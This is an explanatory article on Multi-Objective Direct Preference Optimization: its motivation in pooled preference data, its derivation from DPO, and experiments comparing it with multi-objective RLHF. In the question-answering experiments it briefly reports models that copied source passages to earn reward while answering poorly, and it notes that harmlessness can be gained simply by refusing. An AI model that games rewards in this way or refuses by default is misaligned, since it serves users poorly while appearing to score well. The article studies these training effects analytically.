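# Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO)

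## What problem was MODPO designed to solve?

Multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO) is a method for training language models to balance several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, without reinforcement learning. It produces a set of models, each with a different balance between the objectives, from which a developer or a group of users can choose. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory, introduced MODPO in *Beyond One-Preference-for-All*, a preprint dated 5 October 2023. They published the final version, *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in August 2024.

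### Why one reward model can fail people

Zhou and colleagues use the example of a prompt asking a chatbot for the home address of the Secretary of State. The chatbot could give a private address, give the address of the public office, or refuse. Someone who judges only helpfulness will favour the private address, because the user asked for it, while someone who judges only harmlessness will favour the refusal. Neither is wrong, and someone who cares about both could reasonably choose the office address.

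Developers train chatbots on judgements of this kind. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person judged better, and fit a reward model to these preference data so that preferred answers get higher scores. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard procedure as pooling all the judgements and training a single reward model on them. For the address prompt, the pool would contain contradictory judgements about the same pair of answers, with no record of which standard each person applied.

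In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that helpfulness and harmlessness "often stand in opposition" and collected a separate preference dataset for each. Models they trained for helpfulness alone were far easier to provoke into harmful output. But collecting the data separately does not prevent the conflict if a developer merges the datasets before fitting the reward model.

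*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses the effects of such a merger. It calls anything that influenced a judgement but is missing from the data "hidden context", such as the standard the judge applied or who the judge was. The paper proves that, given enough comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a reward model fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often they beat the alternatives on average. This ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much the answer matters to them. The paper gives the example of a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot with mostly well-off customers. Most of them prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority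 gains a little, but poorer students lose information they need to work out whether they can afford college.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) produced the same effect in a small experiment. They built preference data on film reviews from two groups: a majority that wanted positive sentiment and cared little about length, and a minority that wanted concise text and cared little about sentiment. A language model trained on a single pooled reward wrote very positive text and ignored concision. Because the researchers constructed the two groups, the experiment shows how the effect can arise, but not how often it does in real preference data. They also proved a lower bound on how far such a model falls short of the best model for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the population shrinks.

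Real annotators disagree. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates between 63% and 77% in three major projects. One of these was OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The project used about 40 contractors, but to save money, most comparisons were each labelled by only one of them. The InstructGPT paper states that no one could train a system aligned to everyone's preferences at once, and suggests training different models for groups with different values, an approach that MODPO takes up.

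Helpfulness and harmlessness do not always conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness, and on both. The helpfulness-trained models did best on ordinary tests of helpfulness, but the harmlessness-trained models did better on adversarial tests that penalise answers that only look helpful. The study still concludes that training one reward model on both objectives creates tension between them within the model.

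### From judgements to a trained model

The standard way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Ouyang and colleagues carried out in three steps. They first fine-tuned a language model on answers written by people, which produced the reference model, the starting point for the later steps. They then collected preference data and fitted a reward model to it. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that get high scores from the reward model.

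Each item of preference data consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a simple case. Asked who the president of South Africa was, one model named Jacob Zuma; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the user should check for recent changes. The annotator chose the second answer. To turn many such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that one answer wins depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

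$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. DPO, described below, depends on this property.

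In the last step the developer trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$; a larger β keeps the two closer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) was an early use of this penalty on language models. A reward model is only an approximation, and Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, training often ends in nonsensical text that scores well. Most developers have maximised this objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model.

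Pooling people's preferences can make the trained model more one-sided than the people themselves. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider a population in which 80% prefer one answer and 20% the other. The Bradley-Terry model converts these four-to-one odds into a reward gap of log 4, or about 1.39. Maximising the RLHF objective then divides that gap by β before turning it back into odds. If the reference model favours neither answer, a typical β of 0.1 raises the odds to 4 to the tenth power, about a million to one, so the majority's answer appears 99.9999% of the time. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, the odds are 16 to one, and the majority's answer appears 94% of the time.

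Amplifying the majority's preference has some merit, because it also cancels out annotators' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Bai and colleagues' data, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random noise. Pooling is a sensible way to handle noise but a poor way to handle raters who hold different standards, and a pooled dataset gives no way to tell the two apart.

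### Direct preference optimization

RLHF is also awkward to run. The developer must train several models and keep generating new text from the one being trained. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) called the procedure complex and often unstable in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their alternative, DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

It starts from a known fact about the RLHF objective: for any reward $r$, there is an exact formula for the best model. That model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The rescaling factor, $Z(x)$, is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which nobody can compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the best model $\pi_r$:

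$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In words, an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of how much more probable training has made it, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now the property of the Bradley-Terry model becomes useful. The two answers in a comparison share a prompt, so they share the term with $Z(x)$, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two language models. With $\pi_\theta$ for the model in training, each answer gets a score that stands in for its reward:

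$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares the scores of the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This is an ordinary classification loss for predicting which answer the annotator chose. At the start, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both scores are zero and the prediction for every pair is 50%. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest changes on pairs that the current model ranks wrongly.

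Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO beat PPO-based RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text and matched or improved on it in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO had become a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

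DPO needs less compute than RLHF but targets the same optimal policy, and the pooling problem lies in that policy. The million-to-one result of Slocum and colleagues holds for DPO as well as RLHF.

### Several objectives at once

To avoid pooling, a developer can give each objective its own preference dataset and reward, then decide how much each objective should count. The developer does this by choosing preference weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, which are non-negative and sum to one. Linear scalarization combines the rewards into a weighted sum, $w_1 r_1(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y)$. The following invented scores for the address prompt show how the choice of response depends on the weights.

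| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum at weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Sum at weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum at weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private address | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Office address | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.6 |

The private address is the best reply when helpfulness carries nearly all the weight, the refusal is best when harmlessness does, and the office address is best in between. None of the three beats another on both scores. No choice of weights could justify a vague reply scoring 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness, because the office address beats it on both. The Pareto front is the set of options that remain after all such inferior ones are removed, so no objective can improve along the front without another getting worse. For language models, each point on the front is a whole model, scored by its average rewards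 over many prompts. Zhou and colleagues wanted to supply a range of models along this front because they assumed that people differ mainly in how they weigh shared objectives.

Before MODPO, the direct way to do this was multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF). The developer fits one reward model per objective, chooses a set of weights, adds up the weighted rewards, and runs reinforcement learning on the sum with the usual KL penalty. Each run produces one model for one set of weights, so to get a different balance, the developer keeps the reward models but repeats the reinforcement learning from the start.

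Zhou and colleagues objected that this approach makes training unstable and requires too many runs. Casper and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with deep networks is often highly sensitive to its starting conditions and hard to reproduce, and Zhou and colleagues argued that conflicting rewards make these problems worse. With weights in steps of one fifth, two objectives require 6 runs, three require 21, and four require 56. Coarser steps would require fewer runs, but Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) warn in *Rewarded soups* that a small change in preferences can change the best model considerably, so a sparse grid may miss what a particular user wants. They also judged the approach unscalable because of the computing, memory and engineering work it requires.

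The argument that reinforcement learning required too much computation was stronger than the argument that it was unstable. Rame and colleagues had used it to train a 7-billion-parameter summarisation model on weighted sums of two rewards, and instability did not prevent them from obtaining a good range of trade-offs at that scale. To reduce the number of runs, they proposed training one model per reward and averaging the models' parameters in different proportions. This requires only one run per objective, but each run still uses reinforcement learning.

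DPO removed the need for reinforcement learning, but only for a single objective. Its loss needs comparisons made by the same standard the trained model is meant to satisfy, and annotators do not label pairs of answers by a weighted standard such as 70% helpfulness and 30% harmlessness. They label one dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Merging the two brings back the hidden context that made the single reward model fail, because the labels no longer show which standard was used. Zhou and colleagues therefore had to find out whether DPO's approach of replacing the reward with the model's own probabilities still works when the reward is a weighted sum and each dataset covers only one part of it.

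## How does MODPO combine objectives without reinforcement learning?

DPO's approach still works for a weighted sum of objectives. Zhou and colleagues showed that a developer can train on the comparisons for one objective and account for the others by subtracting a number inside the loss. The result is still a classification loss on a fixed dataset, so the language model does not have to generate text during training.

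### Deriving the loss

Suppose a developer has $n$ objectives with true rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and has chosen the weights. Let $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ be the model that maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty. DPO's formula holds for any reward, including a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

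Let $k$ be an objective with its own preference data, such as helpfulness. Moving the other rewards to the right-hand side and dividing by $w_k$ isolates the reward for that objective:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

As in DPO, the term with $Z(x)$ cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Below, $y^+$ is the chosen answer and $y^-$ the rejected one, so that $w$ refers only to weights. The gap between their rewards is:

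$$r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big[\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathbf w}(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big(r_i(x,y^+) - r_i(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

The true rewards for the other objectives are still unknown. Zhou and colleagues replace them with fitted reward models $\hat r_i$, and replace $\pi_{\mathbf w}$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$. Putting the gap into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the MODPO loss, averaged over the preference dataset $\mathcal D_k$:

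$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D_k}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{w_k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i \neq k} w_i \big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)}_{\text{margin}}\Big)\Big]$$

For the prompt asking for an official's home address, an annotator judging helpfulness might choose the private address over a refusal. The private address scores much lower on harmlessness, so the margin is negative, and subtracting it raises the predicted chance that the private address is chosen. The model can therefore fit the annotator's choice without making the private address more probable. When the chosen answer is also the safer one, the margin is positive and the model has to favour that answer more strongly. If $w_k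 = 1$, the other weights and the margin are zero, so the loss is the same as DPO's.

### Two training stages

In the first stage, the developer fits a reward model for each objective other than $k$. In the second, the developer trains one language model for each set of weights, always on the comparisons for objective $k$. The reward models don't depend on the weights, so the developer fits them only once.

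Zhou and colleagues skipped the first stage in their question-answering experiments because suitable reward models were already public. For their safety experiments, they trained a harmlessness model with DPO and used its scores $s_\theta(x,y)$ as the harmlessness rewards. The DPO training also produced a ready-to-use language model for users who care only about harmlessness.

MODPO adds two lines to standard DPO code. The first takes the difference between the two answers' rewards on the other objectives and multiplies it by those objectives' weights. The second subtracts the result from DPO's score gap and divides the difference by $w_k$.

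Reinforcement learning requires a much more complex setup than MODPO. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) counts four large models that PPO keeps in memory at once: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model and a critic, which estimates future reward. MODPO trains on fixed answers, so a developer can compute all their rewards before training starts. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) points out the same advantage for a related method.

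### A worked example

In an invented example, a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, which are equally probable under the reference model, and β is 0.5. The helpfulness reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, while the harmlessness reward is 0 for A and 3 for B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins 88% of helpfulness comparisons and B wins 95% of harmlessness comparisons.

With equal weights, the weighted reward is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by β gives log-odds of 1 in favour of B, so the best model gives A with probability 0.27.

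MODPO reaches the same result from helpfulness comparisons alone. When A is the chosen answer, the margin is −3. Before training, the score gap is zero, so the predicted chance that A wins is $\sigma(3)$, or 95%. Annotators choose A only 88% of the time, so training lowers A's probability. The 12% of comparisons that B wins produce larger updates than those A wins, because the prediction was further off. The prediction falls to 88% when A's log-odds reach −1, which again gives A a probability of 0.27. The trained model therefore usually gives answer B, although A won most of the comparisons in its training data. Training on harmlessness comparisons, with helpfulness in the margin, gives the same probability.

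A simpler way to extend DPO is to add up the DPO losses for the separate datasets:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta; \mathcal D_i)$$

Zhou and colleagues call this DPO loss weighting and used it as a baseline, which MODPO outperformed. Loss weighting averages preference probabilities instead of rewards. With equal weights, it fits A's average win rate of 46% across the two datasets, and the resulting model gives A with probability 0.43. The table compares the probability of A under the two methods.

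| Weight on helpfulness | Weighted-reward optimum and MODPO | DPO loss weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The difference grows when one answer is much worse on some objective. Suppose B's harmlessness reward is 10 instead of 3 because A is dangerous. With equal weights, MODPO cuts A's probability to 0.03%. Loss weighting leaves it at 38%, because B already won 95% of harmlessness comparisons and its win rate can rise only to 100%. But MODPO gains only if the reward model has measured the gap correctly. Comparisons that B almost always wins contain little information about whether the gap is 6 or 10.

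### When MODPO and MORLHF have the same optimum

Zhou and colleagues say that MODPO is guaranteed in theory to produce the same optimal models as MORLHF. Their proof shows that adding a margin does not restrict the preferences that a language model can represent. For any reward $r$ and any function $g(x,y)$, the best model for $r + g$ has scores equal to $r + g$, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting $g$ from those scores recovers $r$ up to the same term, which affects neither the preferences nor the best model. So if a language model's scores exactly fit the preferences for objective $k$ after the margin is subtracted, the model is optimal for the weighted reward.

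Real training meets this ideal only under several conditions, including that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. This assumption fails if annotators judge helpfulness by conflicting standards. It also fails when one answer always wins, because only an infinite reward gap gives a win probability of 100%. Fisch and colleagues argue that this problem is common, since most datasets contain only one or a few judgements per pair. A flexible language model can then keep lowering the DPO loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero. A larger β slows this down, but the probability still moves towards zero.

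The same reasoning applies to MODPO, because a finite margin cannot offset a score gap that grows without limit. If the data in the worked example contained one win for A and none for B, the loss would push A's probability towards 1 for any positive weight on helpfulness. Stopping training early avoids this, but the balance between objectives then depends on how long training runs as well as on the weights. The reward models in MORLHF can overfit in the same way, although Fisch and colleagues argue that explicit reward models are easier to regularise.

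The margin rewards must also be accurate. If the harmlessness model in the example gave B a reward of 2 instead of 3, MODPO with equal weights would produce A with probability 0.50 instead of 0.27. MORLHF would miss the true optimum in the same way if it used the same reward model.

Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, tested how much such errors matter. Their loss has the same form as MODPO's with two objectives, but the number in the margin is a rating of the same overall quality that the annotators compared. They swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected answers in up to 30% of the data. Performance fell quickly when the ratings had a large weight in the loss, but hardly changed when that weight was a quarter as large. With MODPO, a developer can't simply give an unreliable reward model less weight, because the weights represent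 what a user wants.

The data must cover the answers that the best model would give. In the example, the loss fixes only the ratio of A's probability to B's. If other answers were possible, a model that gave A and B in the right ratio but gave other answers 99% of the time would fit the comparisons equally well. Fisch and colleagues proved that the optima of the DPO loss can include models that put nearly all their probability on answers absent from the training data. The error bounds of Viano and colleagues also grow as coverage gets worse. MORLHF has an advantage here because the model generates new answers during training and the reward models score them, though those scores may be wrong for unfamiliar text.

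Finally, the language model must be flexible enough to represent the optimum. Viano and colleagues note that even DPO's derivation needs this assumption. When it fails, MODPO and MORLHF can produce different models, because MODPO minimises classification errors on a fixed dataset while MORLHF maximises reward on the model's own answers. Zhou and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, so their experiments searched only part of the range of possible models.

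### Reward scales and small weights

Equal weights give objectives equal influence only if their rewards have similar scales. In the worked example, equal weights favour B because the harmlessness gap of 3 is larger than the helpfulness gap of 2. The objectives balance only when helpfulness has a weight of 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these gaps depend on how consistently annotators choose one answer over the other, so an objective on which annotators agree more has more influence at the same weight.

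Reward models from different sources can score text in different ways. In Zhou and colleagues' question-answering experiments, the relevance and factuality models gave +1 or −1 to each segment of a sentence, while the completeness model gave one continuous score to the whole answer. Differences in scale matter because doubling all of an objective's rewards in the margin has the same effect as doubling its weight. DPO scores can also serve as margin rewards, but Fisch and colleagues found that these scores tend to grow without limit as DPO overfits. Longer training in the first stage could therefore increase the influence of the objective they represent in the second.

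A developer who trains models at many weights can still find a good range of trade-offs, because rescaling a reward only changes which weights produce which model. The scale of the rewards matters more when a user asks for a particular balance. Developers can rescale the rewards to have the same spread, but they must then choose which answers to measure it on. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, replaces the weights by maximising one primary objective while keeping each of the others above a chosen threshold.

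Very small values of $w_k$ cause a different problem, because the loss divides both the score gap and the margin by $w_k$. A weight of 0.01 multiplies them by 100. In the worked example, the untrained model would predict a win for A with near certainty. Comparisons that A won would produce almost no update, while the few that B won would produce very large ones. At the optimum, the comparisons for objective $k$ have almost no influence, and the model mainly matches the rewards in the margin.

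The loss is undefined at $w_k = 0$. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the harmlessness model from the first stage for that weight. In question answering, the lowest weight they gave to the objective with preference data was 0.1. When both objectives have preference data, a developer could also swap their roles and train on whichever has the larger weight.

### Objectives without preference data

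MODPO needs preference data for at least one objective, but some objectives have only a scoring rule or a classifier. To handle this case, Zhou and colleagues label pairs of answers at random and treat the labels as an extra objective. Random labels favour no answer, so the reward behind them depends only on the prompt and does not affect the best model. All the real objectives then go into the margin, and the random objective gets a weight of 1:

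$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(s_\theta(x,y^+) - s_\theta(x,y^-) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The best prediction for a coin flip is 50%, which requires the expression inside $\sigma$ to be zero. The loss therefore trains the model until the gap between its scores equals the gap between the weighted rewards. With equal weights, the gap in the worked example is −0.5, which again gives A a probability of 0.27.

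If $d$ is the difference between the two gaps, averaging the loss over both outcomes of the coin flip gives $\log(2\cosh(d/2))$, or about $\log 2 + d^2/8$ when $d$ is small, so the random labels turn classification into something close to least-squares regression. Labelling each pair only once adds noise, which a developer could remove by including every pair in both orders. Zhou and colleagues used random labels to train on relevance, factuality and completeness together.

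### Other losses with a margin

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) classes MODPO as a multi-objective method and describes its margin as a way to maintain performance on objectives already optimised. That description is too strong, since a large weight on helpfulness can make the model less harmless than it was after the first stage. Because the survey groups methods by purpose, it separates MODPO from others with nearly the same loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the form these losses share, which subtracts a target margin from the difference between the two answers' scores before applying the logistic function.

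The method most similar to MODPO is a length penalty for DPO. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park et al., 2024) found that DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those in their training data, although annotators had only slightly favoured longer ones. Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeated the DPO derivation, which added the difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers to the loss. This is equivalent to MODPO with brevity as the other objective, and they acknowledged the similarity. At matched average lengths, models trained with the penalty had win rates close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge. Zhou and colleagues' GitHub repository for MODPO includes a script to reproduce the length experiments, which they describe as a simplified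 version of MODPO's question-answering experiments.

DPO treats a narrow win and a clear win alike, so *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) uses a margin to require a larger score gap when the chosen answer is much better. This margin comes from human ratings or an automatic score for the same quality that the preferences measure, whereas MODPO's margin comes from other objectives and can therefore favour the rejected answer. Viano and colleagues show that when such a loss uses accurate ratings of the same quality, its optimum is the one DPO would reach with a smaller β. The model therefore moves further from the reference model but does not balance a new objective.

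Other methods drop the comparisons and train the model to match reward differences directly, with a squared loss:

$$\Big(s_\theta(x,y) - s_\theta(x,y') - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\Big)^2$$

Gao and colleagues do this repeatedly, generating new answers from the latest model and using that model as the reference for the next round. Fisch and colleagues use a fixed dataset and guard against errors by training with a family of plausible reward models instead of a single one. With a weighted sum as the reward $r$, this loss has the same optimum as MODPO and doesn't divide by $w_k$. However, the developer needs a reward model for every objective, whereas MODPO learns one of them directly from the annotators' choices.

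## What have experiments with MODPO found?

In theory, MODPO and MORLHF have the same best models, so Zhou and colleagues tested which method comes closer to them in practice. They ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024 on 7-billion-parameter models, which are small and dated by today's standards. MODPO did at least as well as MORLHF overall and needed less than a third of the computing time. Other researchers have since tested MODPO on slightly newer models of similar size. It usually beat simpler extensions of DPO but did worse than some newer methods.

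### Safety

The safety experiments used BeaverTails, a dataset of answers to prompts meant to provoke harmful output. It has separate human labels for which answer is more helpful and which is less harmful. Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 examples from it and started every run from a reproduction of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. For each method, they trained models at six weights on helpfulness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

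The experiments also compared MODPO with two baselines besides MORLHF and DPO loss weighting. One is DPO soups, the DPO version of Rame and colleagues' method. It trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness with ordinary DPO, then averages the two models' parameters in proportion to the weights on the two objectives.

Best-of-n leaves the language model as it is. The reference model writes n answers to each prompt, reward models score them, and the user sees the answer with the highest weighted score. To make the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues tried to choose n so that best-of-n would move as far from the reference model as MODPO did. They measured that distance with the formula

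$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model grows very slowly with n. Doubling n from 64 to 128 raises it only from about 3.2 to 3.9. With β = 0.5, best-of-n matched MODPO's divergence at n = 64. With β = 0.1, MODPO moved so far from the reference model that the matching n was too large to run, so the comparison used n = 128.

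The first tests used synthetic labels for which answer in each pair was more helpful and which was safer. The labels came from two public reward models trained on the full BeaverTails data. The same two models also scored the trained language models' answers, so the labels and the test used the same standard. MODPO's front was at least as good as MORLHF's at both values of β. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while MORLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing to answer, whereas it has to search for a helpful answer.

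At β = 0.1, the two methods gained similar rewards for a given distance from the reference model. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a larger lead, but its models also moved somewhat further from the reference model. MODPO beat DPO soups and loss weighting at both settings.

In the second round they trained on the real human labels, with β = 0.1, and had GPT models compare the trained models' answers with the reference model's. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because rating replies to these prompts for helpfulness would have violated GPT-4's content policy. MODPO again had a better Pareto front than MORLHF.

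Two details of the setup seem to matter little. Performance was similar when Zhou and colleagues swapped the roles of the two datasets, and when they used an ordinary reward model in the margin instead of DPO scores.

### Long-form question answering

The other task was to write long answers to questions using passages from Wikipedia. The dataset, QA-Feedback, contains overall preferences between answers and marks three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. Zhou and colleagues paired overall preference separately with relevance, factuality and completeness. They gave overall preference a weight of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 and set β to 0.5.

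MODPO beat MORLHF on all three pairs of objectives at similar distances from the reference model. Its lead was larger for relevance and factuality than for completeness. Zhou and colleagues suspect that combining the discrete relevance and factuality rewards with a continuous preference score made reinforcement learning noisier.

They also tried three objectives at once, with weights in steps of one third. They first combined relevance, factuality and completeness. A model can satisfy both factuality and completeness by copying the source passage, so this was close to a two-objective problem. They then ran a second test with overall preference in place of completeness. MODPO had the better front in both tests, by a large margin in the second.

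In the two-objective experiments, some models also copied passages outright to avoid factual errors or omissions when overall preference had a low weight. Copying can earn the reward but often answers the question poorly, so a better Pareto front does not always mean better answers.

Another weakness of the scoring is that the reward models that guided training also graded the results. Best-of-n benefits most from this because it picks the answer those models score highest. It scored far above every other method, and Zhou and colleagues left it out of the main comparison as an unfair oracle. Of the other two methods, this should if anything favour MORLHF, which directly maximised the preference score used in the test, while MODPO learned overall preference from the comparisons and never used that reward model. MODPO's lead is therefore more impressive than it first looks, although it is still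 a lead in reward-model scores.

### Cost and design of the original tests

The saving in computation is the clearest result. These are the GPU hours needed to train one language model:

| Task | MODPO | MORLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| Question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 | 3.6 |

At these rates, training six safety models would take about 24 GPU hours with MODPO and 83 with MORLHF. MODPO saves time mainly because it doesn't generate text during training, so it would probably save time on other datasets too.

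The evidence on quality is weaker. No people judged the answers, which Zhou and colleagues list as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on multi-turn dialogue and mathematical reasoning. They also evaluated each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the checkpoints on a front, which makes the plots easier to read but selects the best results after the fact. Scores vary by chance between checkpoints, especially on a small test set like the one in the synthetic safety experiments, which had about 500 examples, so the best of many checkpoints will look better than a typical one. They selected MORLHF checkpoints the same way, so the selection doesn't clearly favour MODPO. But a developer who trains once at each weight and stops at a fixed point should expect a somewhat worse front than the published one.

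### What happens when the labels conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* that conflicts in the training data harm MODPO, even though it is designed to handle conflicting objectives. A pair of answers conflicts when one objective favours the first answer and another favours the second. In BeaverTails, 53.83% of pairs conflict. In HelpSteer, a dataset with ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, the share rises from 12% with three objectives to 18% with five.

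They built training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs conflicted, and trained Alpaca on each with MODPO and with DPO soups. As the share of conflicts rose, the fronts of both methods fell on both datasets. The drop was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With 90% conflicts, DPO soups did little better than the model before training.

Li and colleagues explain this with DPO loss weighting. When two labels conflict, they write, the two losses are exact negatives of each other and pull the model in opposite directions. The algebra doesn't support this. Let $z$ be the gap between the model's scores for answers A and B. The DPO loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ if the label favours A and $\log(1+e^{z})$ if it favours B. Both are always positive, so neither can be the negative of the other. If the objective that favours A has weight $w$, the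 weighted loss is

$$w \log(1+e^{-z}) + (1-w)\log(1+e^{z})$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(z) = w$. The gradients do pull in opposite directions, but they balance at a compromise that depends on the weights. At $w = 0.8$ the model favours A by odds of four to one relative to the reference model, and at $w = 0.5$ it favours neither. The argument applies even less directly to MODPO, which uses one label for each pair and puts the other objective in the margin.

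Conflicting pairs also carry the information about the trade-off. If both labels favour A, the weighted loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ for every value of $w$. Loss weighting on a dataset with no conflicts would therefore train the same model whatever weights the user chose, and DPO soups would average two models trained on identical labels. With MODPO, the weights could still change how strongly the model prefers an answer, but they would rarely change which answer it prefers. Li and colleagues found that removing conflicts narrowed the range of behaviour the weights could produce. They suggest this happened because the data had become less varied.

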